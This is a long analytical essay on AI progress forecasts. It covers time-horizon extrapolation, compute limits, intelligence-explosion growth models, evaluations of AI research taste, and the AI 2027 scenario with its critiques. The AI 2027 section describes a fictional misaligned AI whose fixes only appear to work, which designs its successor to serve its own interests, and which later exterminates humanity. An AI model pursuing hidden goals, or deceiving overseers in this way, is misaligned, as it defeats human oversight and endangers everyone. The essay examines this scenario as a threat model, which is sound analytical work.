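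The extra output seems to have been real work, since pull requests grew larger and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. But reviewers could not keep up. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically grew from 19% to 84%. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on the main AI tool rose about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. This was a favourable setting, with no limits on AI use and many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the measured gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance.

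In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) asked how much of the extra code became finished software. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The figures below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

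| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The number of new apps grew in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps during the apps' first three months did not.

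Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by how badly code substitutes for human effort at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. For a single stage in which the two inputs count equally (a simplifying assumption), that gives

*output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)*

If the two inputs, code and human review, both start at 1, output is 1. When the same people have to review all the code, multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and multiplying it by a million raises output by only 26%.

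This is strong evidence against inferring economic output from a benchmark trend. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a laboratory can use an experimental program without releasing it or finding customers for it. The bottleneck can also move. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI had taken over much of the reviewing within a year, though we can't tell from merge and reversal rates whether it caught the subtler faults.

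AI's success rate on ordinary office tasks has risen steadily, but far more slowly than time horizons. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, at a quality that is just good enough.

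### "1,000 times as capable"

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend a measure too literally in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They cite the finding that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months. Six years of this would bring 10.3 doublings, making the tasks about 1,250 times as long, and they conclude that AI will be over 1,000 times as capable as it is today. They add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

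Even if it does, the conclusion doesn't follow. The length of the tasks would grow 1,000-fold, but a task that takes ten times as long doesn't necessarily require ten times the ability. If ability did grow in proportion to task length, Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, would already be about 200 times as capable as GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.5 minutes, and it isn't clear what that would mean.

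The statistical models behind the horizons don't support the multiplication either. They place each AI on a scale of ability, and in the simplest version every doubling of the horizon adds the same amount to ability, so ten doublings add ten times as much as one. Even this is too simple, because Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI.

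How much a horizon moves also depends on how strongly task length affects success. Mertens and colleagues found a rise in success from 60% to 70%. Under the success curve that METR uses, the same rise at a given task length multiplies the horizon by 1.9 if the steepness *b* is 0.7, but by 9 if *b* is 0.2.

An AI's measured time horizon could also rise sharply at very long task lengths without much new ability. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, while a year-long software project is usually many shorter tasks that a team can share. An AI that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra doubts this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

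The argument for rapid takeoff requires AI to reach the threshold where it can carry out research projects, and does not depend on the factor of 1,000. But nobody knows what horizon corresponds to that threshold. METR itself warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over, because the remaining failures may take longer to fix.

### Chips, power, money and data

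Trends in capability also depend on fast-growing inputs. At the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate, the computing power used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, or about 1,000-fold in five years. If chip performance doubles only every two years, in line with Moore's law, developers have to make up the difference by buying more chips or running them for longer.

| Years from now | Computing power per training run | Of which from better chips | Extra chip use needed |
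|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 64 times | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| 5 | 1,024 times | 5.7 times | 181 times |

If chip prices stayed the same, a training run that cost $1 billion today would cost $2.8 billion in a year, $23 billion in three years and $181 billion in five. Developers could quite easily pay for another year or two of this growth, but probably not another five. Chip production would have to grow by the same factor, and so would electricity supply unless each new chip needed less power.

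It is harder to predict when training data will run out. Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers keep finding new ways to generate data when existing data run short, and that no one knows how long this can continue. Programs that grade their own answers can supply endless practice in mathematics and coding. They help much less with work whose quality humans have to judge, so a shortage would probably appear there first.

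A shortage would slow the trend before it stopped it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that horizons grow in proportion to computing power:

*future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)*

"Growth" here means the rate of growth, so if computing power grew at half its old rate, a doubling time of 131 days would become 262. The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power up to 2030. The predicted delays are longer for longer horizons because models would reach these after growth had slowed, whereas a shortage in 2029 would not affect a forecast for 2027.

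AI's costs are falling rapidly, which makes these limits less rigid. Automated research might reduce costs even faster, unless a chip shortage held it back too.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Recent forecasts have mostly been too low. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, implied growth of about 2.4 times over the nine months after its publication in March 2025, but actual growth was about sixfold. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 looked too low within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that would take people more than eight hours.

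Mathematics has changed even faster. djbinder counted 32 famous open problems resolved in six months. The previous record was four in a year, so a forecaster who extended that rate would have expected two. These results are also evidence against the view that AI would remain confined to routine work.

Longer-range forecasts have moved the same way. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. Forecasters who use their evidence well would move their dates later about as often as earlier. A long run of revisions toward earlier dates suggests that they had been too cautious, unless they were copying one another.

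None of this proves that trends usually exceed expectations. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000, and anyone who looks during a boom for failed predictions of a slowdown will find many. But a sceptic can't safely assume that progress will be slower than the trend, because that assumption was usually wrong in 2025 and 2026.

### One year and five years

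Astral Codex Ten suggests using Lindy's law to estimate how long a trend will last when we don't understand what drives it. Under this rule of thumb, a process will typically go on for about as long as it already has. In its simplest form, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *x* ÷ (*a* + *x*) of changing within the next *x* years. When the AI trend was seven years old, this gave it a 22% chance of ending within two more. The post expresses doubt about whether the mathematics applies to AI, and the answer depends on when the trend began. It is almost eight years old if it started in 2019, but only about three if the faster growth since 2024 counts as a new trend.

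| | Over one year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in time horizon, doubling every 196 days | 3.6 times | about 640 times |
| Growth in time horizon, doubling every 89 days | 17 times | about 1.5 million times |
| Chance that the trend changes, if it began in 2019 | 11% | 38% |
| Chance that the trend changes, if it began in 2024 | 25% | 63% |

The trend is usable for forecasting one year ahead. Starting from 12 hours, it gives a horizon of 44 to 206 hours on tasks like METR's, with perhaps a one-in-four chance or less that the pattern breaks. A government or company could reasonably plan for agents that succeed about half the time at well-specified software tasks that would take a person one to five weeks. It would need separate evidence about how much of its own messier work these agents could do.

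Over five years, the same method gives results from about four working years to 9,000, and the upper figure has no practical meaning. Spending would also have to grow enormously for the trend to continue. If the pattern dates from 2024, it is at least as likely to break as to hold, and progress could then speed up or slow down. The trend is good evidence that very capable AI by 2031 is a serious possibility, but we can't use it to work out the probability or the date.

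For that longer period, Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what evidence would change a plan. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for work that AI completed with only high-level supervision had reached 26% by August 2026.

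## Would AI that does AI research make progress much faster?

If AI did all AI research, rather than a quarter of it, progress would probably speed up at once, because a company could run so many AI researchers. The pace after that would depend, as in Bostrom's equation, on whether AI researchers got better faster than the remaining improvements got harder to find.

### A model of the feedback loop

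The usual way to compare these two rates is a growth model that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to a 1995 theory by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the level of AI software, which covers everything except chips that makes AI better, such as algorithms, training methods and data. *A* doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful research. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

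*growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)*

where *c* is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

While people do the research, *L* depends on hiring, and software can keep growing at a steady rate only if the workforce keeps growing too. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as good does twice the work. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

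*growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)*

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the ratio *λ ÷ β*, so the dividing line is *r* = 1.

Suppose that β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a month.

| | λ = 0.6, so r = 1.2 | λ = 0.4, so r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | 7% longer |
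| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 months | 13.9 months |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | half a month | 2 months |
| Time for endless doublings | 15 months | never complete |

The 15 months come from adding 1 + 0.933 + 0.933² and so on, which approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.933). No physical process could fit endless doublings into that time. A fixed set of chips can carry out only so many operations a second, software can use them only so efficiently, and every new version takes time to train and test. Well before the fifteenth month, λ and β would stop being constant. The calculation still shows that progress accelerates for as long as the model roughly holds.

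Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good. One case takes less than twice as long as the other to get that far, although one leads to an explosion and in the other progress slows down and peters out. How long the first doubling takes can matter more than whether *r* is above or below 1.

### What past research suggests about r

Researchers can estimate *r* from the years when people did all the research. If growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. An *r* of 1.4 means software doubles 1.4 times each time total research effort doubles.

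In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gathered such estimates for the research organisation Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Most came from Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in for research effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
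| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to computer vision, where the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4 and so includes both outcomes. They raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4, because these studies leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run and new abilities that do more than save computing power. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because the number of chips had grown throughout the period, which let researchers run more experiments each year and look for algorithms that work only on larger systems. AI systems doing research on fixed hardware would have neither advantage.

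Eth and Davidson concluded that a software-driven explosion was "at least decently likely", and that software progress could be fast even without one. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year, assuming no duplicated effort. They thought this was roughly the current pace of AI progress from software and chips combined.

In August 2025, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) revised the estimate for computer vision step by step.

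| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Improvements run out faster as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

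The adjustments first nearly triple the estimate, then bring it below where it started. Several rest on rough judgement, so Forethought used a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the chance that *r* starts above 1 at about 60%. The range in the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion begins at Forethought's median, so the paper's tenfold speed-up assumes returns at least that high.

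### How large the speed-up could be

Forethought's simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The company gets no more chips. Nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review, so the absence of governance is largely built into the simulation.

In Forethought's simulation, software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Forethought based this range partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct answers implied a tenfold speed-up. Several other methods gave higher figures, but Forethought chose 8 to be cautious. From then on, *r* falls steadily as software approaches a ceiling, which the simulation places 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace of progress. Forethought calls this distance a massive uncertainty. At the median,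 *r* drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, so a typical run accelerates for a while and then slows.

Forethought estimates a 60% chance that the explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten years into one. It attributes half of recent progress to software, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvement at the recent rate.

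A simple calculation shows where these percentages come from. The right-hand column below uses Forethought's range for the initial speed-up but leaves out the feedback and the ceiling, so progress jumps to a new speed and stays there.

| AI progress | Time taken | Forethought's simulation | Initial speed-up only |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
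| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

Feedback barely changes the one-year figures, because runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly cancel out. The headline probabilities therefore depend mostly on the initial jump, and the evidence for that is a few surveys and rough calculations. Feedback matters much more for the most abrupt outcomes. It doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months, and no run without it reaches ten years' progress in that time.

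All these probabilities are conditional on full automation, so the overall probabilities are lower. But the simulation leaves out growth in computing power, which would add to the speed-up. Forethought puts little faith in the exact numbers. It concludes broadly that progress averaged over a year could easily become more than three times as fast and might become ten times as fast, but would not become 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

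### Each round of improvement takes time

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds. They design a system, train it and use it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. If a round takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and 12 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one, however large they are.

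Endless rounds can fit into a finite time only if their length shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on would take 4 years altogether. Rounds of 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on would also shrink towards zero, but their total length would grow without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. Software that organises an AI's work can change in seconds, but designing a better main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking equipment could take decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortens the rounds, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally flatten near a ceiling.

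Eth and Davidson had also noted that if software became 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to train its next system three times as fast and the rest to make that system larger. When Forethought added this trade-off to its simulation, the chance of three years' progress in one year changed by only about one percentage point. But developers can make this trade-off only while they can keep shortening training, and Ord expects them to reach a minimum training time.

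Ord's mathematics makes an infinite explosion much less plausible, but it does little to rule out a dangerous one. As Ord points out, research that simply ran ten times as fast would deliver a decade of progress every year without runaway growth. His analysis also implies that an *r* above 1 today is evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, because whether growth runs away depends on returns across the whole range of future software.

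### Would a shortage of chips hold AI researchers back?

The most important technical objection to a software-driven explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers but no extra chips would soon have far more proposals than it could test. If no amount of thinking could make up for the missing experiments, the supply of chips would limit the speed of progress, and better AI researchers would spend more of their time waiting to run experiments.

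Its force depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), between computing and labour, the same measure that Demirer and colleagues estimated for code and human effort. Suppose that wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible will then raise its ratio of computing to labour by σ%. With *K* for computing power, and equal weights for simplicity, research effort is

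*effort = (½ × K^s + ½ × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of *K × L*. The table shows what happens when computing power stays at 1 and labour grows from 1.

| σ | Effort with 900 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 30 times | no limit |
| 2 | 240 times | no limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what each case means for the growth model. If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating when λ is larger than β, as before. If σ is 1, only labour's share of λ counts. With equal weights on labour and compute, λ would have to be more than twice β for progress to keep accelerating, so progress in the earlier example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, would slow down. Forethought assumes that σ is 1, and its median *r* already includes this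 reduction.

If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort. Progress could then run away only if β were negative, meaning that improvements got easier to find as software got better. But in that case human researchers could have started an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the staff and computing power that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Based on raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which would mean that thinking could readily replace computing. But leading models were also growing, so each full-scale experiment needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu instead used the number of nearly full-scale experiments a company could run, σ was −0.10.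 A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. There are only 27 yearly observations, the staff counts include people outside research, and wages are estimated partly from job advertisements. The least reliable figure is computing power for research. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and the lower estimate depends on that number.

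The disagreement is therefore about whether progress requires experiments on systems nearly as large as the leading ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AIs doing the research could also catch errors before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. But some methods that work in small systems may fail in large ones, and small experiments can't always show which.

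### Can AI choose good experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how much more progress better judgement can get from the same chips. It compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. Each model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code, so programming skill made no difference. Every attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much chip time a model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score.

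Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, released in 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as them. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool, and the probability that improving research judgement alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation.

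The quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Models' speed at reaching a given result has therefore improved much faster than their ability to surpass it. The best human experts also kept one advantage. They first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

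TasteVal is good evidence that better thinking can replace some experiments, which counts against a σ near zero. But each of its experiments fit on one chip, so it can't show whether better thinking can also replace full-scale training runs. The tasks also came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

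### Research without a score to improve

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it learned from. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to AI models, extra money for chips and full internet access to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results, a method Kirgis and colleagues call *shadow evaluation*.

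The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in their computing systems, though most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. They also began with ideas similar to those of the human authors. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests, and never fundamentally changed course again. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors later criticised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

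Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Opus 4.8 was also tested in TasteVal, where it used computing power 84% as efficiently as the best human attempts. The same model was therefore close to expert level when it had a fixed problem and a score to improve, but did very badly when it had to decide what would count as a good answer. This difference between the tasks explains much of the difference in results, though newer models may also do better on open-ended questions.

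Agents show a similar weakness when they choose their own research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers rated five papers produced this way. The reviewers gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. Human experts might have judged the papers differently.

If people still had to supply this kind of judgement, AI could speed up research a great deal without starting the feedback loop in the growth model. Suppose human judgement takes a fifth of the time on a project and AI cuts the time for everything else, including the experiments, to almost nothing. The project would then go about five times as fast, and better AI could not make it much faster until it took over some of the judgement. But five years of progress in one year would still be a rapid takeoff.

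### New concepts and plateaus

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that current methods will close this gap. He argues that AI systems get better at objectives people set for them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code, whereas the greatest scientific advances created new frameworks that nobody could have specified in advance as targets. He asks what numerical objective would have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. On this view, anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to explain how optimisation could produce new concepts, and keep producing them at an accelerating rate.

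TasteVal gives this objection some support. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify the originality of 540 final submissions by AI models. It found no component new to the research literature in these or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts' submissions contained no new components either. Of these, 72% combined known methods, 20% adjusted a standard one and 8% changed part of an existing method. This supports Clark's view that much AI research advances without new concepts.

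Optimisation also doesn't rule out new concepts. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, but it eventually produced brains that discovered calculus. That took an extremely long time, so the example doesn't show how soon AI training might lead to new concepts.

Klainerman makes a similar distinction about AI's recent successes in mathematics. He accepts that AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is technically impressive, but thinks we learn little about real fluids from it. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that AI would also propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. If mathematicians began to build on theories that AI had invented, that would be strong evidence against Klainerman's view.

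If he is right, AI could still speed up the refinement of existing methods. But it would run out of good improvements, and *r* would fall below 1, sooner than Forethought expects. His objection is therefore more about how far an explosion could go than about whether automated research would be faster at first.

Sceptics can also point to the modest results of self-improvement experiments so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly rewrites its own programming software and tests the new versions on benchmarks, but people designed the tests and the overall procedure. Whitfill and Wu report that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. Halving the training time would take 69 improvements of that size. Klainerman thinks both systems fall far short of self-sustaining acceleration.

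Ord likewise expects gains to run out quickly if an AI keeps redesigning the software around it while the underlying model stays the same. But such a plateau is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, in which each AI would also train a better successor. In TasteVal, newer models kept making progress for longer. After 30 of the 40 hours, 21% of GPT-5's attempts made further progress, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. People built those newer models with AI's help and a growing supply of chips, so the comparison doesn't show whether AI could continue the improvement without people or more chips.

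## What does the AI 2027 scenario predict, and how has it held up?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. Growth models of AI research describe how fast progress could become. The scenario adds dates and the actions of companies and governments, which those models leave out. It is the most detailed published version of the five-premise argument. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people have read it, including the American vice president, JD Vance.

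Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. In 2021 he published a forecast of the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what followed. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also rewrote the scenario to make it readable, so the praise comes from a colleague. The other authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard.

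Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw that draft away and started again. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI strongly affects its own development, and they thought events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than the scenario describes.

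The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year for AI to arrive, but their medians were later because AI could easily arrive much later than 2027 but hardly much sooner. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

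### The milestones and the two endings

By early 2026 in the story, an AI called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace, and in February Chinese spies steal it. OpenBrain then passes four milestones. The speed-ups below compare its software progress with that of people working without AI.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
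| Superhuman coder: does the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

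The scenario's endings diverge after October 2027. By then, OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, and an insider has leaked this to the press. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee lets the work continue because China is close behind. OpenBrain's fixes only appear to work, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. The American and Chinese systems later agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which at first builds factories and solar panels around people. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much of an obstacle. It infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

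In the slowdown ending, the committee stops relying on Agent-4, and OpenBrain goes back to building weaker systems whose reasoning people can read, starting with Safer-1. The government brings American AI development under central control, and the United States eventually reaches an agreement with China. The committee has the same powers in both endings, so in the race ending governance fails to keep up even though a body with authority to stop the project exists. Human survival in the scenario depends on one decision by a few people, who would have been under less pressure to slow down without the leak.

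The slowdown ending avoids extinction but leaves a small group in charge of superintelligence. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario's two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, and the second might also count as an existential catastrophe.

### Where the dates come from

A timelines forecast published with the scenario estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive. It relies heavily on METR's measurements of time horizons, but the forecasters had to judge how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need and what curve the growth would follow until then. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the forecast, expected the wait to be about three times as long as the other forecasters did. Lifland's own median arrival date was 2030, later than his model's median of December 2028.

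The takeoff forecast covers the rest. For each step between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need without AI's help and with no extra chips, then shortened this according to how much AI would speed up the work. If the speed-up rises smoothly from *m₁* to *m₂*, by the same percentage for each unit of progress, then

*calendar time = (human time ÷ m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁)*

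AI 2027 estimates that people would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. If AI speeds up research by a factor that rises from 25 to 250 over that stretch, its formula cuts the time to about three and a half months, close to the gap in the story.

The 19 years of human time is an unmeasured estimate, and AI 2027's takeoff forecast gives it an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. The same formula converts that range to between two weeks and six years of calendar time. For the last step, to superintelligence, the interval for human time runs from 2.4 years to a million. Even if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence would run from June 2027 to after 2100.

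The speed-ups are estimates too. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but they estimated that overall progress would be only 5 times as fast because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. The figure of 25 comes mainly from asking AI researchers about hypothetical cases. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the takeoff forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty". They believed they had to rely on judgment because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

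### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) published the most thorough critique of the timelines forecast, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The forecast's model is only about 300 lines of code, and much of the critique concerns one option in it, which makes time horizons grow faster than exponentially because each doubling takes less time than the last.

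The table illustrates how much this assumption matters by comparing a constant doubling time with one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling. In both hypothetical cases, the first doubling takes five months and the target is a one-year task (2,000 working hours).

| Present time horizon | Wait if doubling time is constant | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 months | 34 months |
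| 1 minute | 84 months | 42 months |
| 1 second | 114 months | 45 months |

If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an AI that can manage only one-second tasks reaches the target just 11 months after one that can manage hour-long tasks. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months (5 ÷ 0.1), so the curve reaches any target by then, wherever it starts. The forecast date therefore depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on what AI can do today.

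The data were not enough to establish that shape of growth in 2025, and Moss's comparison of curves shows that they were still not enough in 2026. Horizons may eventually grow faster if AI learns to divide long projects into shorter tasks, as Cotra suggested, but that doesn't show that the speed-up had started by 2025 or how strong it would be. The reply *The practical value of flawed models* defends using imperfect forecasts, but its author had also set the probability of this kind of growth to about zero when running the code.

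The forecasters replied that their model was still the least bad one available, and that publishing it let other people see and criticise their reasoning. They had helped titotal with the critique, and Lifland checked it for errors. An updated model, released shortly before the critique appeared, addressed some of the objections, but titotal thought most of them still applied. The forecasters also acknowledged an error in a graph they had shared.

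In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz valued the critique's substance but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. A forecaster may have good reasons to expect a break with the past. Still, the critique removes most of the support the model seemed to give to a 2027 date. The forecasters' judgement that such an early date was plausible remains, and a reader can accept it without the model.

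### Is the race ending too bleak, or the slowdown too hopeful?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questions the scenario's prediction of extinction rather than its dates. He points out that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet even in the race ending, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and a civilisation that could do that could also protect itself much better against disease.

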